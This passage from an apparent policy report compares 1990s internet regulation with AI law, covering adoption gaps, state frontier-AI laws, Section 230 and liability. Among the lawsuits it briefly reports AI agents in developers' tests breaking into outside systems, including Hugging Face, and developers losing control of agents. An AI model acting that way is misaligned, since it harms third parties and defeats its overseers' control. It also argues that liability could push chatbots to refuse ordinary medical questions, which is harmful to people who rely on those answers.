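| Workers using generative AI for their job, early 2026 | 43% | 32% (from 26% in Italy to 36% in Britain) |
| Firms using AI to produce goods or services, early 2025 | 7% | 4% (EU average) |
| Working time saved, averaged over all workers | 2.3% | 1.0% to 1.8% |

Bick and colleagues estimated how many European workers would use AI if Europe had the American mix of ages, education, occupations, industries and firm sizes. The gap in AI use between American and European workers averaged 10.9 percentage points across the two survey rounds, and differences in this mix accounted for 6.1 of those points, or 55%. Occupation, industry and firm size mattered more than age, sex and education.

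When they also accounted for whether the employer encouraged workers to use AI, nearly all of the gap disappeared. Among workers who had received neither AI tools nor training, 47% used AI if their employer encouraged it, compared with 10% of the rest. Companies that reward good performance and deal with poor performance were more likely to encourage AI use. Bloom and colleagues found something similar about computers in the 1990s, and Bick and colleagues adapted their questions from the same line of research.

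The result is a correlation, as Bick and colleagues say, and differences in encouragement may partly reflect other causes. Employers have more reason to encourage AI where it is useful, and workers who like AI may be more likely to remember being encouraged. European law could also be a factor. A German manager who worries about data protection or the works council may never recommend a chatbot, and the survey would record this as a lack of encouragement.

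EU rules are a poor explanation for the whole gap in AI use between Europe and the United States, because use varies widely within the EU. More than 35% of firms in Denmark, Finland and Sweden used some form of AI in early 2025, compared with fewer than 10% in Greece, Poland and Romania, though all six countries are in the EU. Sweden's mix of workers and firms accounts for its entire gap with the United States. Britain, which has left the EU and does not have the AI Act, also uses AI less than the United States, and would use it even less if it had the American mix of workers and firms.

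The difference in AI use also matters little so far. If Americans save 0.5 to 1.3 percentage points more of their working time and turn all of it into output, that is worth about $0.50 to $1.30 on an hour that produces $102. The gap in hourly output with the euro area was $21 in 2025. But Bick and colleagues also found that industries with more AI use had grown faster on both continents since 2019, by more than the time savings alone would predict. They do not claim that AI caused the growth, and fast-growing industries may adopt new tools sooner.

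Van Ark reaches a similar view of Europe's problem from productivity data. In this account, the main obstacle is that new technology spreads slowly between firms, and Europe's gains from AI will depend on data, skills and reorganised workplaces. Van Ark lists rigid product, labour and capital-market rules among the causes.

### The price of entry

Pierre Omidyar wrote the first version of eBay over a long weekend in 1995. Google needed more resources, but its search engine was already running when the company raised $25 million from venture capitalists in 1999, about $48 million in 2025 prices.

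Training a leading AI model requires much more money up front. The version of New York's RAISE Act under debate in June 2025 applied to models that cost at least $100 million to train (Rinehart 2025, *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic*). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2023 that GPT-4 had cost more than that. Google's 1999 funding round would have paid for about half of a training run at the bill's minimum, and developers have to spend that money before they know whether the model is any good.

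This weakens both mechanisms for the companies that build frontier AI. Few people can afford to try at this price, so light rules cannot produce thousands of cheap experiments. The investors are also not much like the ones in Chander's imagined meeting. The leading developers have billions of dollars and large legal departments. Large legal claims could still hurt them, but they are not as fragile as a year-old photo-sharing site was in 2005.

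Companies that build products on top of these models are much more like internet companies. A two-person start-up can rent a model by the request, put a product online within days and drop it if nobody uses it. The internet's lesson about cheap experiments applies well to these companies, and heavy advance rules on every new use of AI would probably do the damage that light-touch advocates fear. Public debate often treats "AI companies" as one group, although the evidence from the internet fits the small ones far better than the large ones.

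A rule for frontier AI developers may also fall on fewer than a dozen companies, whereas a rule for websites in 1997 would have fallen on thousands of companies and hobbyists. Light-touch advocates can reply that a small group of rich companies may welcome rules that keep others out. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that OpenAI openly advocated licences for powerful models in 2023. This is a good argument against licences but a weak one against requiring developers to publish a safety plan, which is a much lower barrier.

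The comparison between frontier AI developers and the Bell telephone companies, whose lines regulators opened to rivals, is weak for now because a start-up that dislikes one developer's prices can usually switch to another's model. It would become stronger if only one or two developers could keep up, or if developers began to favour their own products over those of their customers.

### Speed and national security

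AI also strengthens the Framework's argument about the speed of change. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, nineteen months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and lawmakers had to rework the text to cover chatbots. About 8% of EU firms used AI between 2021 and 2023, and 20% did by 2025. Fast change is also a problem for after-the-fact enforcement, since a five-year court case may end with a judgment on a product that no longer exists.

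Governments also care more about AI as a source of national power than they did about online shops. In the 1990s the main exception to the hands-off approach was encryption, which American officials wanted to be able to break. Hatz lists strategic importance as a similarity between AI and nuclear technology, and private control as a difference. In that second respect, AI is closer to the internet.

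This affects the light-touch argument in two ways. Its supporters give rivalry with China as the main reason for urgency, and if the leading country gains a lasting advantage, each year of delay does more harm than it did with websites. But governments rarely leave a technology alone when they consider it vital to their security. The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since 2022, which is heavy regulation of the industry's most important supply. A country can restrict exports and still keep its domestic rules light, but then the 1990s are a guide to only part of its policy.

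### What the state laws require

California, New York and Illinois have passed the main American laws on frontier AI. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes them as sharing one core template. They cover companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 calculations and put the heaviest duties on those with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

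| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 |
| Large developers publish a safety framework | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | From January 2028 |
| Other duties | Protection for whistleblowers | A statement of who owns the company, renewed every two years | Regular summaries of risks from the company's own use of its models |

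A framework must state, among other things, what level of danger the company considers unacceptable, how it reduces the danger, how it protects unreleased models from theft, and what it does after an incident. The laws address extreme cases. New York's covers the risk that a single incident kills or seriously injures more than fifty people, or does more than $1 billion of damage.

New York's RAISE Act doesn't require developers to get the state's permission to release a model, but they must publish a report on a new model before releasing it. A developer that already includes the required information in a system card has complied. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), from the law firm Wiley Rein, also notes that the state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and that private citizens cannot sue under the Act.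 Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the maximums were previously $10 million and $30 million.

These advance rules are light, and mostly require a company to tell the public and the government what it is doing. Illinois goes furthest, because it also requires an outside auditor to check.

### The cost of compliance

Rinehart, of the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), estimated the work involved by having several leading language models read the RAISE bill in June 2025. Their estimates ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 in each later year. The table applies the first-year figures, at an assumed $200 an hour, to a developer just above the revenue threshold and to an imaginary start-up that spends $2 million a year.

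| First year | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Hours | 1,070 | 2,810 |
| Cost at $200 an hour | $214,000 | $562,000 |
| Share of $500 million in revenue | 0.04% | 0.11% |
| Share of a $2 million budget | 11% | 28% |

The cost is trivial for the large developer but would be crippling for the start-up, so it matters a great deal that the threshold in these laws exempts the start-up unless it trains a model of frontier size.

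The hours are a rough guess. Rinehart, a critic of the bill, takes the wide range as a sign that its costs are unpredictable. Another article from the same institute, AEI's *How Much Might AI Legislation Cost in the US*, calls compliance estimates "notoriously unreliable". Unlike the bill, the final law has no audit requirement, but it makes large developers help pay for the new state office that oversees them. Even at ten times the high estimate, the cost would be 1.1% of revenue for a developer at the threshold, and the biggest developers earn many times the threshold.

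Delay could cost more than paperwork. A company with $500 million in annual revenue earns about $42 million a month. If preparing documents delayed a new model by a month, and the delay cost a tenth of that month's revenue, the loss would be $4.2 million, about seven times the high estimate. The laws do not require a waiting period, so a delay this long seems unlikely, but a law that required government approval before release could easily cause one. An advocate of light rules has a much stronger case against that kind of law.

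A developer that passes the computing threshold but not the revenue threshold still has to publish reports on its models and report incidents. Under the bill text on the New York State Senate website, the computing total includes both the original training and any later modification. A small company that adapts someone else's very large model may therefore be unsure whether it has become a frontier developer, and would probably have to pay a lawyer to find out.

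### Europe's AI Act and the dates

The AI Act entered into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. Eight bans on practices such as social scoring took effect in February 2025, and duties for developers of general-purpose models followed that August. Most of the burden falls on "high-risk" systems, such as software that sorts job applications or scores people for loans. The duties for these systems were due to start in August 2026. In June 2026 the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) press release announced a vote of 423 to 57, with 174 abstentions, to postpone them. They now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products, according to the Council of the EU's *Timeline*.

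Most of the Act therefore cannot explain Europe's lag directly, because companies have not yet had to comply with it. When Bick and colleagues ran their surveys, in mid-2025 and early 2026, only the bans and, for the later survey, the duties on model developers applied. Europe's weakness in technology is also much older than the Act. According to Bruegel, Europe accounted for 22% of the world's high-tech research spending in 2003, against 55% for the United States. By 2013, before the GDPR and the AI Act, its share had fallen to 18%.

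Bruegel also cites China, whose best models were close behind the American ones in March 2026 despite strict rules. The Chinese government regulates through a stream of decrees, which creates the uncertainty that investors dislike. This is good evidence that heavy regulation does not prevent a country from building leading models, but weaker evidence about how much it reduces investment. Private AI investment in China has been about a quarter of the American total, and perhaps lighter rules would have raised it. Besides its protected home market, China has industrial electricity at less than half the EU's price.

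China's success under rules on chatbot content is little evidence of how developers would fare under other types of rules. Chinese developers must control what their chatbots say, and they can do much of this by choosing training data and filtering the finished product. A rule that limited how much computing a company could use, or made it wait for approval, would restrict the development of the model itself.

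### Rules that investors expect

Supporters of light regulation can answer the argument from dates by saying that investors look ahead, so a law can scare them off years before it applies. Anyone funding a European hiring-software company since April 2021, for example, has known that strict duties were coming. The GDPR record makes this plausible, since app launches started to fall before that law took effect.

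The EU partly concedes the point in its amending law. A recital in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) says that late technical standards and late national preparations had produced a burden "heavier than expected". The postponement may not calm investors. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) calls the changes more cosmetic than real, and argues that the EU has only gained time while keeping excessive demands on high-risk systems. A founder who could not tell in 2025 what the Act would require may still not know in 2027.

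Expectation of the Act could therefore explain some of the gap that has opened since 2021, but not the gap that existed before. If the Act deterred investors, European start-ups in high-risk fields such as hiring and credit should have lost more funding since 2021, relative to their American counterparts, than European start-ups making games or translation tools. Equal relative losses in both groups would suggest some other cause.

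The other complaint concerns the American states. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, describe an "emerging patchwork", and because each law covers any developer whose models people in the state can use, one legislature can impose duties on companies all over the world. For frontier developers, the burden is still small. A company that reports every incident within 72 hours also meets California's 15-day deadline, and one framework can serve all three states. In the worst case, fifty states would each pass a law with no overlap at all, and the high estimate would come to

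50 × $562,000 = $28.1 million

or 5.6% of revenue at the threshold. That would be a serious cost, but the three laws so far overlap almost entirely.

The patchwork is a bigger danger to small companies, and it comes from other laws. A ten-person firm that sells hiring software in every state may have to follow different rules on notices, bias testing and appeals in each, with no $500 million threshold to exempt it unless a legislature writes one. Reading fifty laws costs that firm as much as it costs Google. But the FRONTIER Act would mainly override state rules for frontier developers, so it would help the companies that can best afford a patchwork and do little for the hiring-software firm.

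## Whether liability rules for websites fit AI developers

Section 230 rests on the premises that a website with millions of users cannot check every post before it appears and that anyone harmed by a post can sue the person who wrote it. Masnick, who has defended the law for years, argues on his blog Techdirt that it exists to put liability on the responsible party and that its greatest benefit is ending baseless suits at the earliest stage.

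Section 230 protects a service only for information from "another information content provider", a term that covers anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating the information. A site that helps write something therefore loses protection for it. In 2008 a federal appeals court applied this rule to Roommates.com, which made people state their sex, their sexual orientation and whether they would bring children before they could search for a flatmate. The court held that the site had partly created the resulting profiles.

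### Chatbot answers

Suppose a new patient asks a chatbot about the dentist from the earlier example, and it falsely answers that she treats patients while drunk. In the review site example, Section 230 protected the site, but she could still sue the reviewer, at least in principle. This time there is no reviewer, because the patient only asked a question and the developer's own system wrote the accusation. If the developer had immunity, the dentist would have nobody to sue.

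The premise about checking holds up better, because a popular chatbot writes far more in a day than any staff could read. But a developer, unlike a website, chooses the training data, tests the model before release, and can retrain it or filter its answers for every user at once. After the dentist complains, the developer can also look for a source that supports the accusation, whereas the review site could not know whether its user was telling the truth.

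Some chatbot answers are closer to a user's post on a website, because there is someone other than the developer to sue. A chatbot may quote a web page that somebody else wrote, or a user may tell it to write a fake news story about a dentist and then publish the story.

Cox and Wyden, who wrote Section 230, said in 2023 that it does not protect a chatbot's own output. No American appeals court appears to have ruled on this, and the cases so far have mostly depended on ordinary law. In July 2026 a Delaware judge let the conservative activist Robby Starbuck sue Google over false claims by its Bard chatbot, including accusations of sexual assault. According to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026), the judge said the case's early stages depended on ordinary defamation precedents.

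Starbuck still has to meet the high American standard for public figures, which requires showing that the publisher knew a statement was false or recklessly ignored the possibility. He claims that Google deliberately built in a bias against him, and his source for this is the chatbot itself. The judge called the theory "sensational" but would not reject it before the two sides had exchanged evidence. *Defamation by AI Hallucination* (Calvert, 2026) discusses what it would mean to prove a company's state of mind this way.

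Developers can win under ordinary law too. In May 2025 a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI against the radio host Mark Walters, whom ChatGPT had falsely linked to embezzlement. The journalist who got the answer did not believe it, and OpenAI had warned users that ChatGPT makes mistakes.

In Europe, a Munich court has given a clearer answer. Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, had falsely tied two Munich publishers to scams by confusing them with other companies. Google did not respond adequately to the publishers' complaint, and the court ordered it to stop making the claims. Glyn Moody reported on Techdirt that the court treated the summary as Google's own content, unlike the links it passes on, so Google is directly responsible for the summary.

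Other suits concern physical harm. The widow of a man killed in the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University says ChatGPT helped the gunman plan it. OpenAI replied that it could not have known his plans and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The widow has argued that the First Amendment does not shield the company, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a mother sue the chatbot company Character.AI over her 14-year-old son's suicide. The judge treated the app as a product for design-defect claims and was not yet prepared to hold that its output was protected speech.

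### Agents that act

An AI agent can buy goods, send messages and run programs. Section 230 concerns publishing, and an agent that orders the wrong medicine or breaks into a server has not published anything. The reasons behind the law still help show who should pay for the harm.

| | Could the company prevent the harm? | Is there somebody else to sue? |
|---|---|---|
| A user's post on a website | Not before it appears | Yes, the author |
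| A chatbot's answer to a question | Not every time, but it can test and retrain the model | Usually not |
| An agent's purchase for a user | Partly, for example by asking the user to confirm | Often the user |
| An agent's act in the developer's own test | Largely, since the developer designs the test | No |

In August 2026, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, touched on agents acting for users. Perplexity, an AI company, offers a browser whose assistant can shop on a user's behalf. Amazon told Perplexity to keep the assistant off its site, and sued under the federal hacking law when Perplexity didn't. The judges threw out a preliminary order against Perplexity, reasoning that the assistant "is a tool, not a person", so it cannot itself "access" a computer in the law's sense. On Techdirt, Masnick reads the ruling as saying that the user is the one who accesses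 the computer.

Holding the user responsible for what an AI agent does makes sense when the user asks for toilet paper and gets it, but less sense when the agent does something the user neither asked for nor could have foreseen. A user who asks for a cheap flight cannot make the agent safer, and usually has little money to compensate anyone whose system the agent damages.

No user was involved in the summer's incidents, in which agents that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing broke into outside companies' systems. Masnick reports a general view that neither company is likely to have broken the federal hacking law, partly because it requires intentional access and no human decided to break in. But a civil claim for negligence requires only carelessness.

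### The companies' own design

Courts have narrowed Section 230's protection for websites, which it was written to cover. A federal appeals court held in 2024 that TikTok's automated recommendations were the company's own speech. According to the Mass Law Blog, courts now tend to block claims about users' content and allow claims about a platform's design.

The clearest example came on 10 April 2026, when Massachusetts's highest court unanimously let the state sue Meta for designing Instagram to addict children. CP24's *Meta must face youth addiction lawsuit by Massachusetts, court rules* (2026) reports that no state high court had considered the question before. The judges reasoned that the state was not trying to hold Meta liable for users' posts. A month earlier, a California jury had found Meta and YouTube liable for a child's mental distress because of addictive features, according to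 Crowell & Moring's *In Massachusetts, Section 230 Does Not Immunize Meta* (2026).

Meta argued against the California verdict that people come back for other people's videos and pictures, so a claim about addiction is really a claim about content (Law360, *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict*). Goldman agrees that the line between a company's conduct and its users' content is unstable, and wrote in *With Opinions Like This, Congress Doesn’t Need to Repeal Section 230* that the Massachusetts ruling "severely limits, or perhaps eliminates" Section 230 in that state. A chatbot's developer cannot easily make Meta's argument, because its chatbot wrote the content. If choosing which stranger's video to show can count as a company's own conduct, then composing an answer almost certainly does.

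The two largest government suits against an AI developer concern the company's conduct and its promises. In one of them, filed on 1 June 2026, Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, over ChatGPT. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) lists ten counts, including negligence, strict liability (responsibility for harm even without carelessness) and public nuisance, with penalties of up to $10,000 per violation. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by September the state was also asking the court to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails.

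In California's suit of 16 November, Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment, and that this testing led to the July break-in at the AI company Hugging Face. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports Bonta's claim that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI answers that the suit singles it out for a problem every major developer has found, and that it has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards.

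Bonta is relying on California's Unfair Competition Law and on public nuisance, a claim against conduct that endangers the community. The penalty is $2,500 per violation, so the stakes depend on what counts as one:

- 80 incidents × $2,500 = $200,000
- 1,000,000 misled customers × $2,500 = $2.5 billion

The second figure assumes an invented number of customers. The suit's other demands may matter more to OpenAI. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to adopt new practices and give up its profits from risky ones.

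Both suits enforce general laws after the fact, which light-touch advocates usually accept. But 1990s internet policy combined few advance rules with a shield from many lawsuits. An AI developer today also faces few advance rules but has no comparable shield, so its legal risk is higher than a website's was in 1997, even where no legislature has passed an AI law. To copy the 1990s policy in full, Congress would have to give AI developers a similar immunity.

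### Bills in Congress

Several members of Congress want to make it easier to sue. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed in 2023 to remove Section 230 protection for any claim involving a service's use or provision of generative AI. That exclusion is so broad that it might also cover an ordinary review site that uses AI to summarise its users' posts. In December 2025 a group of senators led by Lindsey Graham and Dick Durbin introduced a bill to repeal Section 230 after two years. An earlier bill by Durbin and Hawley would treat AI systems as products and let people sue over them in federal court.

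The 2026 bills respond partly to the agent incidents. Hawley and Chris Murphy proposed civil and criminal liability for developers and operators of agents that hack (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). In October, Trahan, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, proposed the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). None of these bills has become law.

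The best-known proposal to shield AI developers from liability is the RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025. It would protect developers from civil suits when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use their systems, provided that the developer publishes documents describing the model and its instructions. The protection would not cover recklessness, and the professionals would remain liable to their patients and clients. The bill is closer to the conditional copyright rule of 1998 than to Section 230.

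Preemption could also shield developers from liability. In September 2026, Senate negotiators were drafting a bill that would give developers of the most advanced models a duty to design against catastrophic risks, let the government block unsafe releases, and override state AI laws. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, notes that they had published no text. It was therefore unclear whether the override would extend to ordinary state liability law, the basis of the Florida and California suits.

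Eleven AI bills cleared committee in the House over the summer, but none had reached the floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the Democrats who take over in January may try to clarify when AI companies are responsible for harm.

### What liability does to innovation

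No published study appears to have measured how lawsuits affect AI development. The closest evidence comes from manufacturing and medical devices, where companies have been liable for their own products for decades. This is better evidence for AI than the cloud investment figures, which concern liability for copies that customers made.

Liability can discourage innovation by raising its cost, or encourage it by making safer products worth more. *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation* (Viscusi and Moore, 1993) compared large American manufacturers in the 1980s and found both effects. At low to moderate liability costs, companies that faced more liability spent more on research, relative to their size. The increase was 15% at the sample average. At very high costs, companies that faced more liability spent less. A comparison of companies at one time cannot fully establish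 that liability caused these differences, since ambitious new products may themselves attract more lawsuits.

Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo, who study innovation at the University of Toronto and Harvard Business School, have used changes in law and circumstances to better isolate how liability affects invention. Their first study looked at American states that limited doctors' liability for malpractice between 1985 and 2005. Crotti (2016) reports in *Does Tort Reform Actually Stifle Medtech Innovation?* that patents on medical devices fell by 14% in those states, whereas they should have risen if liability mainly held back invention. The decline was clearest in fields with many malpractice claims, such as surgery and orthopaedics. The likely reason is that doctors who fear being sued pay for devices that reduce the risk of injury, so demand for those devices fell when the limits eased that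 fear.

In a contrasting case, Vitek, the leading maker of jaw implants, went bankrupt in 1990 after its products failed. Patients then sued DuPont, which had supplied the raw polymer and had far more money. Suppliers of polymers and silicone saw that they could face ruinous suits over devices they had not designed, and many stopped selling to makers of all kinds of implants.

Galasso and Luo (2019), in *When does product liability risk chill innovation?*, compared patents on implants with patents on other medical devices between 1985 and 1995. They left out jaw and breast implants, the main products in the lawsuits, to measure only the effect on other implants. Implant patents fell by 36% relative to patents on other devices. For example, if patents on other devices had risen from 100 to 120, implant patents would have fallen from 100 to about 77.

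The result held up in several checks. The two groups had followed similar trends before 1990. Implant patents by American firms also fell relative to those by foreign firms, which faced the same changes in demand but could buy from foreign suppliers. Galasso and Luo estimate that the missing devices cost at least $4.1 billion a year, before subtracting the value of any injuries that patients avoided. DuPont and the other suppliers invented as much as before, because implants were a tiny part of their sales.

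Congress responded in 1998 with a law that protects suppliers from liability if they don't help design or make the implant. Implant patenting began to recover four or five years later. Galasso and Luo consider this recovery only illustrative, but it is the best available evidence that narrow liability protection can restore innovation.

These results are consistent if the effect of liability depends on whether the liable party can make the product safer. Doctors could buy better devices and manufacturers could redesign their products, but a polymer supplier could do nothing about a badly designed jaw implant except stop selling the polymer. Lawsuits against device makers had a milder effect. In *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, Galasso and Luo found fewer new products in the categories that attracted suits, but no decline in other categories or in the companies' patenting, and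 some sign of safer devices.

An AI developer resembles the manufacturer when its chatbot falsely accuses someone of a crime or its agent breaks into a server. It may resemble DuPont, the supplier, when a start-up builds a careless medical app on its model and goes bankrupt. Galasso and Luo name AI as a natural setting for the same problem, because the harms are hard to predict and many of the firms building on the technology are small. A developer that feared suits over every app might forbid medical uses, and start-ups with good medical apps would lose their supplier too.

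The comparison with DuPont is imperfect, though, because its polymer does the same thing in every jaw, while a model's behaviour can vary and can itself cause the failure. A rule modelled on the 1998 law would have to distinguish harm caused by the model from harm caused by what the start-up did with it.

### The case for a shield

Small companies have the strongest claim to protection. Section 230 lets a website end a weak suit early, but a start-up with a chatbot may not have that option. Starbuck's suit against Google shows how open-ended such cases can be. The judge thought it too early to rule out that a chatbot can examine its own programming, so the parties will argue that question with experts and documents. Google can afford that, but a two-person company would probably settle, even if the suit were weak.

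Websites are already losing part of this advantage. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit ruled that companies cannot immediately appeal when a trial judge refuses them Section 230 protection. *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech* (Cope, 2026), written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, argues that services of every size will now have to fight lengthy suits before they win. A liability shield from Congress for AI would not help small companies much unless it made early dismissal certain.

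The argument is stronger for openly released models. A university group that publishes its model for anyone to download earns nothing from it, cannot see how people use it, and cannot withdraw it. Somebody else can privately remove its safeguards and use it for fraud. If the group were liable for all such uses, it would have good reason to publish nothing, and the companies and researchers who rely on free models would lose them. The group controls only what it releases, so a fair rule could hold it responsible for dangers it knew about or failed to test for.

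Full liability could also make chatbots less useful, for the same reason that it leads the platform in Grimmelmann and Zhang's model to delete too many posts. A developer may earn a fraction of a cent from a good answer to a question about chest pain and lose millions over a bad one. Its cheapest defence is to make the chatbot refuse the question, and most of the harm would fall on people who cannot afford a doctor.

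These arguments support a liability shield that depends on a developer's size, role or precautions. They give less support to immunity for the largest developers, who can pay lawyers and already control how their models behave. A shield for small developers also carries a risk, because a company with few assets has little to lose if its product does great damage.

### Harms larger than the company

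A court cannot collect more than a company owns, so liability gives even a rich developer too little reason to prevent the worst outcomes. Suppose a company worth $500 billion has a model with a 0.02% chance each year of causing a catastrophe that does $10 trillion of damage. A safety measure that halves the chance costs $500 million a year. It would prevent $1 billion a year in expected damage but save the company only $50 million a year in expected liability.

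- The public's expected saving is 0.01% × $10 trillion = $1 billion a year.
- The company's expected saving is 0.01% × $500 billion = $50 million a year.

The measure would bring the public benefits worth twice its cost, but the company only a tenth of its cost. Perfectly functioning courts would not change this, because the company can lose at most $500 billion. The problem seldom arose with ordinary websites, because a libel rarely did more damage than the website could pay for.

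In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, argues that most of the expected harm from AI lies in catastrophes after which compensation would not be feasible. He proposes using tort law, under which injured people sue for compensation, to make companies pay for that risk before a catastrophe happens. When a smaller accident reveals that a company was running a catastrophic risk, the court would add punitive damages to reflect the larger harm that could have happened.

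In the example, the company escapes $9.5 trillion of the cost of a catastrophe, or an expected 0.02% × $9.5 trillion = $1.9 billion a year. Suppose the same weakness in the model also has a 2% chance each year of causing an accident that does $200 million of damage. To recover the missing $1.9 billion, courts would have to add

$1.9 billion ÷ 2% = $95 billion

to the damages for each accident. If the safety measure halves both risks, it now saves the company about $1 billion a year, and the company will pay for it.

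The same numbers also show the scheme's weak point. A company might find a $100 million filter that prevents 90% of the small accidents but does nothing about the catastrophe. The filter would save the company about $1.7 billion a year in expected damages. The real safety measure would then save it only about $145 million and would no longer be worth buying. Weil concedes that companies could have strong reasons to eliminate these "warning shots" without making a catastrophe much less likely. He proposes high damages only for accidents that companies would prevent by the same means as the catastrophe. But a court would have to know which accidents those are, and even the developers often don't know.

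There are other practical objections. Nobody can estimate with much confidence a 0.02% risk of something that has never happened, and a jury that guessed 0.2% would award ten times as much. The Supreme Court said in 2003 that punitive damages should rarely exceed a single-digit multiple of the compensation, and $95 billion on top of $200 million is 475 times the compensation. The first serious accident might also be the catastrophe itself.

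Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung see liability as a "gap-filler" until regulators take over. Weil (2024) replies in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that liability deals directly with the basic problem, which is that developers impose risks on other people without paying for them. Weil also argues that liability doesn't require officials to know in advance which precautions work.

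Weil's fuller plan includes strict liability, by analogy with a neighbour who uses dynamite or keeps a tiger. It would also require insurance, in amounts that rise with a model's dangerous capabilities, according to a Harvard event notice (2026). Insurers would then have a reason to inspect developers before anything went wrong. But they would have to be willing to sell the policies, and Claims Journal reported in July 2026 that insurers were showing more interest in excluding AI risks from their cover. No private insurer could cover $10 trillion in any case. Requiring insurance before a company trains or releases a model is also an advance rule, and if no insurer would sell the policy, it would have the same effect as refusing the company a licence.

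## Whether harms can be corrected afterwards

Light-touch regulation rests on the prediction that people will notice problems while they are still small and be able to repair them or compensate the victims later. If that is right, a government loses little by waiting and learns a good deal. In *Does Permissionless Innovation Even Mean Anything* (2017), Thierer calls flexible remedies that respond to a problem "almost always preferable" to rigid controls that anticipate one. The internet has been in commercial use long enough to compare the prediction with what happened.

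### Security added after the worms

In November 1988 a graduate student released a program that copied itself across the internet and disabled thousands of computers. The Defense Department paid for a team to coordinate responses to such attacks, but most software companies kept treating security as an afterthought. In February 2000 a 15-year-old in Canada knocked Yahoo, eBay, Amazon and CNN offline, and in 2001 several worms spread through Microsoft's products and caused billions of dollars in damage. In January 2002 Bill Gates told Microsoft's staff to put security ahead of new features. In August 2004 an update turned on Windows XP's firewall by default.

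Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, two Princeton computer scientists, draw on this history in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. They point out that nobody responded to worms by restricting access to computers. Companies instead paid outsiders to report flaws, automated their software testing and issued fixes faster. Anyone could download the automated testing tools, but defenders gained more from them because they knew their own systems better. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the change was painful and that government action on security might have prevented some of the damage.

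This is the internet's best example of later correction, though it took about sixteen years. It worked because a company could repair the same program on millions of machines and most victims could reinstall their software. The theft of personal information is harder to correct. In 2017 hackers took the records of about 147 million people from the credit bureau Equifax, including Social Security numbers for most of them. Americans normally keep these numbers for life. Equifax agreed to pay at least $575 million, roughly $4 a person.

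### Facebook's arrival at American colleges

People notice a computer worm when their computers stop working. Harm to mental health is much harder to trace, because depression has many causes and social media reached most young people within a few years. The number of Americans aged 18 to 23 who reported a major depressive episode in the past year rose by 83% between 2008 and 2018, but that figure alone doesn't establish the cause.

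Facebook's staggered rollout made it possible to test this. The site opened at Harvard in February 2004 and spread from college to college until it admitted the general public in September 2006. *Social Media and Mental Health* (Braghieri, Levy and Makarin, 2022) used a version of difference-in-differences, matching Facebook's arrival dates at 775 colleges with 17 rounds of a national survey of students' health. If one college got Facebook in autumn 2004 and another in autumn 2005, only the first had it when students were surveyed in spring 2005. The economists can then check whether students' mental health had worsened more at the first college than at the second since the previous survey.

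Braghieri and colleagues found that their index of poor mental health among college students rose by 0.085 standard deviations after Facebook arrived. If the index follows a bell curve, that moves a typical student from the 50th to about the 53rd percentile. On a standard depression questionnaire, it means 27 students in every hundred with depression instead of 25. The effect is about 22% as large as that of losing a job. They also estimate that Facebook accounts for about 24% of the rise in severe depression among college students over two decades, though they say this estimate relies on "relatively strong assumptions".

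The details suggest students felt worse because they compared themselves with others. The effect was larger for those who lived off campus, came from poorer families or were not in a fraternity or sorority. Facebook's arrival also changed students' beliefs about their classmates' drinking, which appeared in photographs at the time, but not their beliefs about classmates' use of other drugs.

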